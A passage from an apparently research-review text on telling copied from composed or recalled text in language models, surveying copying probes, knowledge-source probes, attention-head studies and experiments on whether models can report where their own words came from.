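Eisenstadt and colleagues describe copying as a hidden control signal and say that the probe detects an intention to copy. The labels cannot establish this because they come from text matching. This method labels a five-token stock phrase as copied if it also occurs in the context, and labels a copied four-token name as not copied. The researchers accept that long matches indicate copying but do not define it.

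Their main argument is that the probe cannot compare strings, because it reads the hidden state of a single token and has no access to the rest of the text. They infer that it must detect a sign that the model has switched from composing to copying.

But the model itself has already compared the text. By the middle layers, an induction head may have found an earlier occurrence of the current token and added information about the token that followed it to the hidden state. Some heads match several tokens in a row, so the hidden state could also reflect the match's length. Although the bottleneck prevents the probe from searching the text itself, a linear probe could still read the result of the model's search from the hidden state.

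The speed results also do not show that the probe works without a match, because SwitchSD never has to rely on the probe's score alone. If the probe is active but the last five tokens do not occur earlier in the context, SwitchSD falls back on the neural drafter.

In an appendix, the researchers settle on a more modest term, "copy-readiness", for an internal signal that predicts when a repetition is likely to match what the model writes next. The difference between 30.0% and 4.7% supports this claim. Readiness only has to predict copying, whereas an intention to copy would help cause it.

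Features of the text can predict readiness too. Ranjan and Venkitesh estimate the chance that the model accepts each drafted token with a formula that uses no hidden states. Leaving out the extra terms for matches of 15 tokens or more, it is

chance of accepting token *k* = σ(β_k + w × (n − 5) + δ × a).

Here β_k depends on the position in the draft, *n* is the length of the match, and *a* is 1 unless the second-best match predicts a different next token. The formula was fitted on general text and tested on requests to edit code. Its estimates differed from actual acceptance rates by about 3 percentage points on average.

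Su and colleagues trained a small neural network for the same purpose. It uses the lengths of the match and the draft, the position in the answer, how well recent copies did, and simple features such as punctuation. On Llama-3.1-8B, 87.6% of the drafts it selected saved at least six tokens, and it selected 79.8% of all drafts that would have done so. The test prompts came from the same 16 datasets as the training prompts, which makes the task easier. These figures cannot be compared with SwitchSD's F1 score because the two studies use different labels and text.

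How much a hidden state adds to these text features is still unknown. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in CopyGen, a tool that helps models reproduce passages exactly. One component uses the final hidden state and log(1 + m), where *m* is the length of the match with the source, to decide when to start copying. A simple way to measure what the hidden state adds would be to train that component with and without the hidden state and score both versions on the same drafts.

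### A test with matched prefixes

A more decisive experiment would give the probe two identical matches, one that the model continues by copying and one that it does not. The experiment would have to use the probe's scores on the words before the two answers diverge.

The whole input cannot be identical in both cases. If it were, the hidden states would be identical too, and the probe would give the same score whatever the model wrote next. Something before the matching words has to differ, but the difference should be as small as possible. With the letter from the earlier example, a researcher could reverse the order of two requests:

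| | Copy | Own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Request | First quote the letter's closing sentence, then write your own. | First write your own closing sentence, then quote the letter's. |
| Shared opening | Please do not hesitate to contact us | Please do not hesitate to contact us |
| Continuation | before Friday | if you have any questions |

Both requests mention quoting and writing, so the probe cannot succeed just by detecting one of those words. The match has the same length and source in both cases, so text-based estimates such as Ranjan and Venkitesh's formula would give both the same score. SwitchSD's labelling rule would mark all seven words of the opening as copied in both.

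If the probe detects only matches, the two versions should score about the same. If it detects readiness to copy, the quoted version should score higher in the text preceding "before" or "if". The researcher could count how often the quoted version scores higher across many such pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

A higher score at "us" might reflect only the hidden state's role in predicting the next word, which differs between the two versions. The next word is the same in both versions at "to" and "contact", so a difference there would have to come from something else. If each word is one token, the five-token match is first complete at "to". A difference at "not" or "hesitate" would be especially useful, because SwitchSD's matching rule cannot yet apply there.

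Confidence could also separate the two versions, since a model may assign "contact" a higher probability when it is quoting. To check this, the researcher could use Zhang and colleagues' source margin, which is the logit of the next source token minus the highest logit of any other token. In Qwen3-8B, the margin usually stayed well above zero inside a copied span and dropped sharply at the first token after it. The researcher could compare only pairs whose two versions have similar margins at the scored word. If the probe still separated the versions, confidence would not explain its success.

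The easiest way to match the words themselves is to give the model the same opening in both versions of the prompt, let it continue, and keep the pairs in which only one continuation is a copy. The researcher should then repeat the comparison on openings that the model wrote freely. The pairs should also cover many phrases and forms of request, or the probe might learn one pattern of instructions instead of copying.

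Equal scores would count against SwitchSD's probe, but they would not show that the hidden state lacks a signal of readiness. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt identified a digit copied from the question only 12–27% of the time, where guessing among ten digits would give 10%. A probe that compared ten versions of the same question, differing only in the digit, identified it 79–88% of the time on average in three models, so the information was present even though the ordinary probe mostly missed it. After a negative result, the researcher should therefore train a new probe on the differences within the matched pairs and test it on new pairs.

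A clear difference in scores would establish readiness but not intention, because hidden states can contain information about later words for many reasons. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict a token several places ahead from one hidden state, and compared them with a baseline based only on token frequency. It describes the representations such probes look for as "planning-compatible", which leaves open whether the model has a plan. To test for an intention to copy, a researcher would have to intervene by shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model writes the shared opening, then check whether "before Friday" becomes more likely after the request for the model's own wording. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show whether any effect is specific to the probe's direction.

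## Separating facts read in the context from facts recalled

Even a perfect copying detector would not show where a fact came from. In the invoice example, "Italy" is recalled text, but adding the sentence "Turin is in Italy" to the context makes other combinations possible:

| Context | Do the weights hold the fact? | Answer | Copied wording? | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions only Turin | yes | "Italy" | no | weights |
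| Adds "Turin is in Italy" | no | "Italy" | yes | context |
| Adds "Turin is in Italy" | no | "an Italian city" | no | context |
| Adds "Turin is in Italy" | yes | "Italy" | unclear | either or both |

A copying detector should give the same result for the first and third rows, although the fact comes from the weights in one and from the context in the other. To train a probe that separates these two sources, researchers need examples whose source they know, so they must exclude cases like the last row from the training data. They can do this by making the context contradict the model or by ensuring that only one source has the answer.

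### Contradicting what the model learned

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, gave models prompts that contradicted what they had learned. They first asked a model to complete factual statements and treated its answers as its knowledge, even when they were wrong. For each fact, they then wrote a statement with a different answer, chosen from those to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and followed it with the original incomplete statement: "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan. Elvis Presley is a citizen of". They labelled the example "context" if the model continued with "Japan" and "weights" if it gave its original answer, "the USA". They discarded all other answers.

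Their probes read the outputs of attention modules and feed-forward networks at several words of the prompt. The researchers sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data. The best probe, which read Pythia-1.4B at the words that state the relation, such as "is a citizen of", was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the first token of the prompt did no better than guessing, as expected, because that token comes before the contradiction.

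Brink and colleagues object that this design mixes the source of a fact with how the model resolves a conflict, because both sources are present and the label records which one the model used. A probe could therefore learn how firmly the model holds a fact, or how implausible the false statement is, instead of where the answer came from. One of Tighidet and colleagues' own results supports this objection. Their probes could predict the label at the false answer, "Japan", before the model had processed the question, when there was not yet an answer whose source they could detect.

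The outcome of a conflict also depends heavily on how the researcher sets it up. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false statement followed by a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time. That fell to 85.1% when the model had answered the question itself before seeing the statement. In another test, telling the models to use their own knowledge cut the rate from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model.

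Models that had already answered also kept their answers more often when the fact was famous. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 84.6% of obscure facts but only 53.8% of famous ones, so a probe trained on such data could score above chance by detecting fame alone. The risk is probably smaller for Tighidet and colleagues, whose models did not answer first, because fame made little difference in that set-up for four of Jeripity Venkata's five models.

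*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) gives an idea of how much of a conflict-based signal is specific to conflict. The researchers derived a direction from the difference between models' hidden states with no context and with a contradicting context, then used it to push the models towards their own answers. On one dataset, this raised the share of such answers from 15.9% to 86.5%. A direction derived from irrelevant contexts raised it to 74.0%, and one from contexts that agreed with the model to 72.6%. The directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875–0.899. Most of the effect therefore doesn't require a conflict, but the remaining gap suggests that conflict adds to it.

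### Making only one source available

Brink and colleagues avoid conflicts altogether. They built a dataset called AttriWiki for each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four steps:

1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages, and GPT-4o mini chose up to three names from each passage.
2. They tested whether the model could produce each name without seeing it. They used a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. A single success was enough to count the name as known.
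3. If the model knew the name, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If the model didn't know the name, GPT-4o mini left it in and removed a different name, so that both groups contained edited text.
4. GPT-4o mini added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", for the model to complete.

This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples per model. The separation is imperfect because the weights may hold some trace of a name that failed all three tests.

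The researchers recorded hidden states at two positions, the first generated token and the last token of the name. For "Mary Shelley", these would be the start of "Mary" and the end of "Shelley", since the models almost always began with the name itself. They then trained three probes at each position. The simplest was a linear probe on the final layer. The second combined all layers,

combined state = Σ α_ℓ × h_ℓ,

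where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and training sets the weights α_ℓ, which add up to one. A linear probe then read the combined state. The third probe also combined layers but replaced the linear part with a small neural network. The table gives the range of macro-F1 across the three models, on articles that the probes had not seen in training.

| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
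|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, combined layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small network, combined layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Combining layers helped much more than adding a network. The linear version relied mainly on layers 14 to 21, out of 28 or 32.

The probe also worked on other question sets without retraining. On SQuAD, where the researchers kept only questions that the model could not answer without the passage, it classified 92–99.6% of answers as read from the context. On WebQuestions, which has no passages, it classified 95.5–99.6% as recalled. Both results are needed to judge the probe because each set has only one correct label, and a probe that always chose "context" would get every SQuAD question right and every WebQuestions question wrong.

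Brink and colleagues' AttriWiki probe scored 0.77–0.81 on conflict questions like those of Tighidet and colleagues, compared with 0.64–0.76 for probes trained on conflicts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the conflict-trained probes read the last token of the prompt, while the AttriWiki probe read the first token of the answer, when the model has started to write "Japan" or "the USA". The AttriWiki probe did poorly on facts about companies and their products, scoring as low as 0.37 on Mistral-7B. AttriWiki contains almost no facts about who owns which product.

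To test whether using the wrong source leads to errors, the researchers paired facts a model could recall with random passages, and facts it could not recall with the right passages. With random passages, answers the probe classified as read from the context were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong than those it classified as recalled. With the right passages, answers it classified as recalled were about 30% more likely to be wrong than those it classified as read from the context.

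### Does the probe detect a visible answer?

AttriWiki's two classes differ in fame and vocabulary as well as in the source of the answer. Names that a model knows tend to be more famous, and passages about them use different words. Brink and colleagues measured this by training classifiers on the passages alone. The classifiers reached a macro-F1 of 0.65–0.67, partly because passages with unknown names contained more phrases such as "born in", while those with known names contained more words such as "countries". The linear probe reached 0.91–0.92 at the first generated token, so vocabulary explains only part of its success.

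But these classifiers never compared the passage with the answer. In AttriWiki, the prompt contains every name that the model reads from the context and none of the names that it recalls. A program that searched the passage for the answer would therefore classify almost every example correctly without access to the model's internals. A probe could do this indirectly by reading the result of an induction head's search, as SwitchSD's copying probe might.

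Three further tests help to separate these explanations. All of them used questions that the model could answer from its weights.

| Passage | Is the answer visible? | Classified as read from the context |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | no | 8% |
| Unrelated, but contains the answer | yes | 28% |
| Relevant | yes | 87% |

The first row shows that the linear probe does not simply detect the presence of a passage. The third shows that it does not simply detect familiar names, because it would then classify that row's answers as recalled. The results in the second and third rows differ greatly even though the answer is in the context in both, so its presence there cannot fully explain the results either.

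Placing the answer in an unrelated passage raised the share of answers the linear probe classified as read from the context, from 8% to 28%. The small network classified 46% of these answers that way. Some of those classifications may be right, since a visible answer can influence the model and the researchers did not verify that every passage was unrelated. The probe might also respond to the similarity between the question and a relevant passage rather than to the model's use of that passage.

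The researchers ran these tests only at the first generated token. The highest scores, up to 0.96, come from the last token of the name, where the model has processed the whole name and can match it to an earlier mention. Researchers would have to run the same tests there before interpreting those scores as detecting a source.

The figure "720" in the invoice summary would make a good further test because it is derived from the context but doesn't appear there. A probe that detects where an answer came from should classify it as context, while a probe that detects whether the answer appears in the context should classify it as recalled.

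### Heads that read and heads that remember

A probe on the whole hidden state does not show which components supplied a fact. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one source. They used a method called AttnLRP, which traces the logit of an answer backwards through the model and assigns part of it to each head. They then compared two conditions:

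difference for a head = average contribution with a false passage − average contribution without a passage.

In the first condition the model gives the passage's false answer, and in the second it gives the true answer from its weights. The researchers called the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest differences "parametric heads". Each group makes up roughly 10–15% of a model's heads.

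The researchers tested the two groups by ablating in-context heads while the model answered from a passage and parametric heads while it answered without one. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating 20 heads reduced performance by 14–64%, depending on the group and the questions, and ablating 100 reduced it by 44–69%. Ablating random heads had almost no effect. The researchers had selected the heads using NQ-Swap, but ablating them also reduced performance on a separate set of trivia questions.

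Ablating parametric heads did little harm when a passage contained the answer, but ablating in-context heads also hurt answers given without a passage. The researchers explain this by dividing the in-context heads into those that process the question, which the model needs wherever the answer comes from, and those that retrieve the answer from the passage. An auditor who sees an active in-context head therefore still has to find out which kind it is.

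Interventions confirmed the roles of the retrieval heads more clearly than those of the parametric heads. When the researchers forced the retrieval heads to attend to a poem title hidden in a biography, the models' outputs contained 87–97% of the title's words on average, compared with 4–16% for random heads. They also inserted the output of a parametric head from a prompt about one person into a question about someone else. The answers then scored 35–44% for containing the first person's details, compared with 7–13% for random heads. Feed-forward layers may supply much of the remaining recalled information, but the study covered only attention heads.

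Kahardipraja and colleagues then built a probe from the retrieval heads. It measures how strongly each head's output supports the first token of the answer, much like the copy score, and learns a weight for each head. Combining the same numbers with the heads' attention locates the token in the passage that the answer came from. AttnLRP can also locate that token, but it requires an extra backward pass.

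| Model | Context or weights (AUROC) | Source token found from attention | Source token found by AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.95 | 97% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.98 | 96% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 84% | 96% |

Brink and colleagues' objection applies here too, because the training examples are conflicts. The two possible answers are different words and usually only one is in the passage, so a text search could also separate most of the examples. The location may be more useful, because it can suggest which of several occurrences of a name the model used.

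### When the passage was in the training data

Retrieved documents often overlap with a model's training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied this case, in which a model could produce the same text by reading or by remembering. They ran each model with and without a passage and took the difference between the hidden states at every layer:

difference = h(with the passage) − h(without it).

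They reduced each difference to a single number by projecting it onto the direction in which the differences varied most. A classifier then used the numbers from several layers to predict whether the passage had been in the training data. In the May 2026 version, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.71–0.95 across nine models, while methods based on the probability of the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

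Even taken at face value, this average difference between two groups of passages would not identify the source of any single answer. Yu and colleagues state that their method "does not certify which source an individual generation used". A model that saw a passage in training can still read it from the context, and a passage that is new to the model may contain facts it learned elsewhere.

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published a revised version that casts doubt on the group difference. A classifier that used only the words in the passages scored 0.965 on the same data. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, so vocabulary and dates could reveal which was which.

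The next test used five Pythia models, whose records list exactly which texts each model was trained on. On 3,994 passages, the hidden-state method scored 0.505–0.510, indistinguishable from guessing. It scored 0.508 on OLMo-2, but that test was too small to detect a weak signal reliably.

The revised version also tested conflicts, where the model's choice is observable. Llama-3.1-8B first answered each question without a passage, then received one passage that agreed with its answer and another that the researchers had edited to support a different one. On 112 questions where it clearly chose one of the two answers, three signals predicted the choice with very different success:

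| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position of the hidden-state difference along its main direction | 0.593 |
| Size of the hidden-state difference | 0.960 |
| Gap between the model's own scores for the two answers | 0.992 |

The gap between the model's output scores, which can be measured without access to hidden states, was the best predictor of the choice. The main direction was the worst predictor but the most effective for changing the choice. Adding a vector along it changed 24 of 110 answers from the model's own to the passage's, while an equally strong intervention based only on the size of the difference changed none.

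### When both sources supply the fact

Each of these studies handles doubly supplied facts differently, but none provides a correct label for them.

| Study | What the label records | Does the training data include doubly supplied facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighidet and colleagues | which of two conflicting answers the model gives | no, the sources disagree |
| Brink and colleagues | which source has the name | no, unless the knowledge tests missed some |
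| Kahardipraja and colleagues | which of two conflicting answers the model gives | no, the sources disagree |
| Yu and colleagues, May version | whether the passage was in the training data | probably, but the label is not the source |

Yu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Paris" both with and without a passage naming Paris. Replacing that passage with a conflicting one that names Rome shows whether the model follows changed evidence, but not whether it read or recalled "Paris" in the original run.

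Suppose the context includes "Turin is in Italy", a fact the model also learned in training, and an AttriWiki probe gives "Italy" a 0.9 probability of coming from the context. This score means that the hidden state resembles those from examples where only the context contained the answer. It does not mean that the context supplied 90% of the fact, or that the model's answer would have changed without the sentence. A two-class probe also cannot show that copying heads and feed-forward layers both supported a word. ReDeEP scores the two kinds of component separately, so both scores could be high.

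The same caution applies to the 87% of answers that Brink and colleagues' probe classified as read from the context when the context and the model's memory were each sufficient. They conclude that models then prefer the context. They may be right, but nobody has independent labels to test this. Context attribution cannot supply those labels, because its scores separated the two sources no better than chance when Trinh and colleagues tested it.

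An auditor can ask the question again without the context to identify many of the facts that the model could have either read or recalled. If the model still answers "Italy", the auditor should record that either source could have supplied the answer, however strongly the probe's output favors one of them.

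## Asking whether the model can tell its own words from given ones

Every detector described so far requires someone to compare texts or look inside the model. An auditor could also ask the model whether it copied the invoice number, but the answer would be useful only if the model could still tell where the number came from after writing it.

A model has difficulty telling its own words from given ones because it reads its output back as context. Once it has written "4418", the next step receives that token in the same form as the "4418" in the invoice. Hidden states depend only on the tokens and their order, so they would be the same if an operator had typed exactly what the model wrote. The model has no record of which tokens it generated and has to rely on clues such as the label on a message or how well the words fit what it was about to write.

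Copying leaves a trace because the output of the induction heads stays in the hidden state at the token before "44", where later positions can read it. But the heads would produce the same output if the operator typed the number, so the trace shows only that the model was ready to copy.

### A shared code for reading and writing

A model uses a matrix to turn each token it reads into a vector, and a matrix to turn its final hidden state into logits for the token it writes. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, while Pythia models learn two separate ones. *Reading Without a Reader* measures how similar the two matrices are with an index that is 0 for unrelated random matrices and 1 for identical ones. Six Pythia models scored between 0.23 and 0.35, so their matrices for reading and writing are partly similar but far from identical. In Pythia-160M, one of the similarity measures behind the index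 rose from 0.015 to 0.494 early in training, then fell to 0.210 by the end.

The index describes the vocabulary as a whole. It doesn't help a model tell one "4418" from another, because every "4418" has the same input vector, whoever supplied it.

In the same study, ablating each model's strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or uncertain in the GPT-2 models. In Pythia-70M, ablating the feed-forward block in the same layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head. Ablating the induction head in Pythia-160M left the model's preference for real words over impossible letter strings almost unchanged, so the head has little to do with recognising words.

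*Reading Without a Reader* withdraws its comparison of reading and writing because the two tests were not independent. The study counted a word as "read" if the model ranked it above a rival, and as "written" if it was the model's top choice. Both scores came from the same next-token probabilities. For single-token words, the top choice always outranks its rival, so a model could never write a word without also "reading" it.

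### The label on a message

Chat software labels each message with a role: "user" for the person, "assistant" for the model and "system" for the operator's instructions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, tested how 25 open models respond to these labels. They wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions and placed each in all three roles, so only the role label and its formatting differed.

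At each layer, they compared the hidden states of the three versions:

R = distance(user, system) ÷ average of distance(assistant, user) and distance(assistant, system).

A small R means that the assistant version stands apart from the other two. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other roles and defined a layer as having a "self-index" if the assistant's ratio was the smallest for at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen models had such a layer beyond the first third of their depth.

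The researchers then asked each model who had written the message. Seven models answered "you" clearly more often for assistant messages than for other messages, and all seven had a self-index. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the rest.

To test whether the answers depended on the self-index, they edited the hidden states of six of these models. In each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated assistant messages from user messages, then replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with values from the user version. The rate of "you" answers fell to 0.07 or less. The reverse edit made the models answer "you" more often for user messages, although its effect ranged from 9% to 126% of the normal difference between the roles. The models still reported the last number in the message correctly at least 93%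 of the time, so the edits had not stopped them from reading it.

None of this shows that a model can recognize text it composed, because no model wrote any of the 150 descriptions. When Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", its answer matched the conversation's label but not the actual writer. Li and colleagues state that they measure the source the conversation assigns. The answer could also depend on small formatting details. The chat format for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages, and omitting that block cut the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10 when the model answered without reasoning first.

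In the invoice summary, the copied "7Q-4418" and the composed "720" both appear in an assistant message, so the role label cannot distinguish them. A copying detector trained by comparing assistant messages with user messages might learn to detect the label rather than copying, which could mislead the researcher.

### Checking words against an earlier plan

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studied whether models can report on their own hidden states. The experiments covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and variants trained to refuse less often. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's hidden state just before it talked about bread and subtracted the average hidden state for other words. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states injects the concept without adding any text.

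In the basic test, Lindsey explained the procedure to the model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. When the concept was injected at the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

In a second experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, using 50 pairs of sentences and concepts. One prompt asked which word came to mind, and a separate prompt asked the model to repeat the sentence. The first answer counted as correct if a judge model, choosing from a list of ten concepts, matched it to the injected one, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to match the original exactly. All the models did well above chance at getting both answers right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

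The injected concept therefore did not overwrite the sentence. Lindsey suggests that the model uses different attention heads for the two prompts, which would fit the division between heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings. But neither prompt included a question about where a word had come from.

The third experiment came closer to that question. Lindsey again asked for the word that came to mind, but inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. The next message asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered that it was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread while the model read the original sentence, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often and tended to accept it as intended.

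Three controls tie this change to the model's earlier hidden states:

- Lindsey compared the effect with that of injecting a random other concept, to rule out a general effect of interference.
- Injecting "bread" during the follow-up question, after the inserted word, did not have a similar effect.
- Lindsey checked that the model could still transcribe the sentence, so the injection had not simply changed what it read.

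Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one. The best layer in Opus 4.1 was slightly past the middle, whereas in the first two experiments it was about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the model uses different mechanisms for different kinds of self-report.

An answer can depend on hidden states and still be false. With the injection, Opus 4.1 accepted a word that Lindsey had inserted and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

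Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone else had supplied the opening of its reply. They started the reply themselves with "Haggis is". On five topics where short openings reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56–0.99.

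After the model had finished its answer, they replaced the stored keys and values of the user's request with those from the request "Describe haggis". The probability of "prefilled" fell to 0.16 on one topic and below 0.01 on the other four. The answer had not changed, so the model must have compared it with a plan stored at the request, and only when it had to report.

This kind of check detects words the model had not planned. If a user asks for an exact quotation, the model plans to quote, so the copied words fit the plan. The model should therefore accept them as intended, just as it would accept a sentence it had composed itself.

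### Recognising unfamiliar text

A model may also respond differently to text unlike its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave five chat models their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model's next-token predictions had the lowest entropy when it read its own answers. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But low entropy is not useful for detecting copying, because entropy also falls when a model copies a passage or recites a memorised one.

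In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether more recent models can report inserted text. They collected harmless preferences that a model expressed consistently, such as preferring independent games to blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. They then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on their form, and never flagged its own text. With the most helpful prompts, it detected 95% of inserted reasoning.

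In another test, the researchers replaced single assistant messages in existing conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling original messages from replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement, so an auditor who doesn't ask about replacements can infer little from a model not mentioning one.

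The models often relied on superficial clues. Rewriting the inserted reasoning in another model's style made Claude models detect it more often. Opus 4.5 also mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident, and removing the tags changed its answers. Some models were more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Opus 4.6 answered "not me" for almost all such transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

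Copied text keeps the style of its source. If a model judged authorship by style, it might classify a contract clause it had copied into its answer as text it did not write, and a paraphrase of the same clause as text it did. Its judgments would therefore not be reliable evidence of whether it had copied the text.

### Information that the answers do not use

A model may fail to report something that an observer can easily decode from its hidden states. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, had Llama-3.1-8B summarise news articles and averaged its hidden states as it reread each summary without the article. A linear classifier using these averages separated the model's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Classifying the summaries by the probability that the model assigned to them worked no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48.

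Despite the title, the classifier, not the model, made the decision in this test. Ardoin and colleagues used only human summaries for comparison, so the classifier may have detected machine-written text in general. They also did not compare the classifier with one that uses only the words.

Laubrock (2026) made that comparison in *Represented but misread* and also asked the models. The study tested six open models with 4–12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, on German texts written by people or by AI. The table gives AUROC for telling AI texts from human ones. The probe figures are medians, and the last column gives the range for the six trained assistants.

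| Texts | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on word frequencies | Models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.28–0.58 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.97 | at least 0.99 | 0.24–0.52 |
| Textbook summaries | over 0.99 | at least 0.99 | 0.36–0.68 |

The hidden states contained information about whether a human or an AI wrote a text, although simple word counts provided it just as well. The models' answers mostly did not reflect this information. An AUROC of 0.24 is worse than guessing and means that the model usually gave "AI" more support for human texts than for AI ones. A general bias against answering "AI" could not cause this, because it would lower the support for every text equally. Assistant training made the answers less accurate in 14 of 18 comparisons.

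The clues also differed between kinds of text, and could even reverse. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspaper articles to chat messages, it tended to rank human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with a median AUROC of about 0.37 for the Gemma 3 models. A probe trained on chat messages and applied to articles did better than chance, at 0.60–0.73.

Training a model to answer the question had the same problem. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to one model's training data. Its answers improved on the newspaper and textbook texts but reversed on the chat messages. A developer who trained a model to report copying from one kind of document would need to test it on other kinds too.

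In a pilot test, Laubrock also showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 chat messages that the two models had written. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. The task was hard because the messages were short and mostly written to imitate particular students. Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages with an AUROC of 0.69–0.90, so the model had some relevant information that could not be seen from its yes-or-no answers alone.

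Identifying who wrote a text differs from identifying whether a model copied it, and nobody has shown the same gap between a model's answers and its hidden states for copying. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a model's "no", when asked if it copied a text, as evidence that its hidden states contain no sign of copying. The copying probe of Eisenstadt and colleagues, for example, might detect a copy even when the model answers "no".

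### A direct test with single words

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) came closest to asking models whether they had copied. It adapted a human memory test. In half of the trials, the model received two words and had to reproduce the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to make up a partner for it. The model was then asked whether it had been given the second word or had made it up. The test covered four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and a Llama 4 model.

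When the question came immediately, every model was right about all the words it had made up. The answer was clear from the prompt, which contained only one word. Accuracy on copied words ranged from 48% for Gemma 3 12B in one set-up to 100% for Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the errors followed trials in which the model had written a different word instead of copying the given one, and the right answer in those cases is unclear.

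In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 trials before any questions about sources.

| | Copied words, correct | Made-up words, correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| With feedback on each answer | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Guessing would give an average accuracy of 50%. Without feedback, the models mostly answered "from outside", which inflated their accuracy on copied words. Feedback removed this bias on average but did not make the models more accurate overall. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and distinguished its own words from copied ones well. Across the models, confidence did not predict whether an answer was right.

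The poor results are surprising because the earlier messages should still have been in the context, where a model could check whether the user had supplied a word. But Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default setting, which may have cut off the earliest messages in long conversations. They also tested only single words and did not examine hidden states.

### What to ask the model

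A model can correctly answer that it copied a string without any memory of copying it. It can search the context for "7Q-4418", find it in the invoice and answer "yes", as a text-matching program would. It would also answer "yes" if the repetition were accidental. Similarly, Yu and colleagues point out that tests of citations check whether a model's output cites a document as a source, but cannot establish that the model used it.

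No published study appears to have asked models which parts of a longer answer they copied and then tested whether their replies depended on the copying heads. A researcher could do this with the invoice:

1. Let the model write its summary, then stop all later positions from attending to the invoice, so that the model cannot search it.
2. Ask whether it copied the invoice number.
3. Repeat the question after replacing the copying heads' outputs in the summary with those from a run in which the invoice had a different number but the summary was the same.

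If the reply changed from "copied" to "made up", that would show that it depends on what the copying heads did. If the reply stayed the same, the model might be guessing from the form of the number, since people rarely expect a model to invent an invoice number.

Until such tests exist, an auditor will learn more by asking the model where the words came from. If the model cites a line in the invoice, the auditor can compare that line with the answer and then check whether the copying heads attended to that line when the model wrote the number.

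## Checking a signal and using it in an audit

A signal that separates copied from composed text in an experiment may fail in an audit, where the documents, the model and the amount of copying can differ. Five checks help an auditor find this out beforehand: comparing the signal with a baseline that uses only the text, testing it on new kinds of text, comparing it with random heads or directions, intervening on the model, and recalibrating for each model. The first checks take little effort and rule out many signals.

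### Comparing the signal with the text alone

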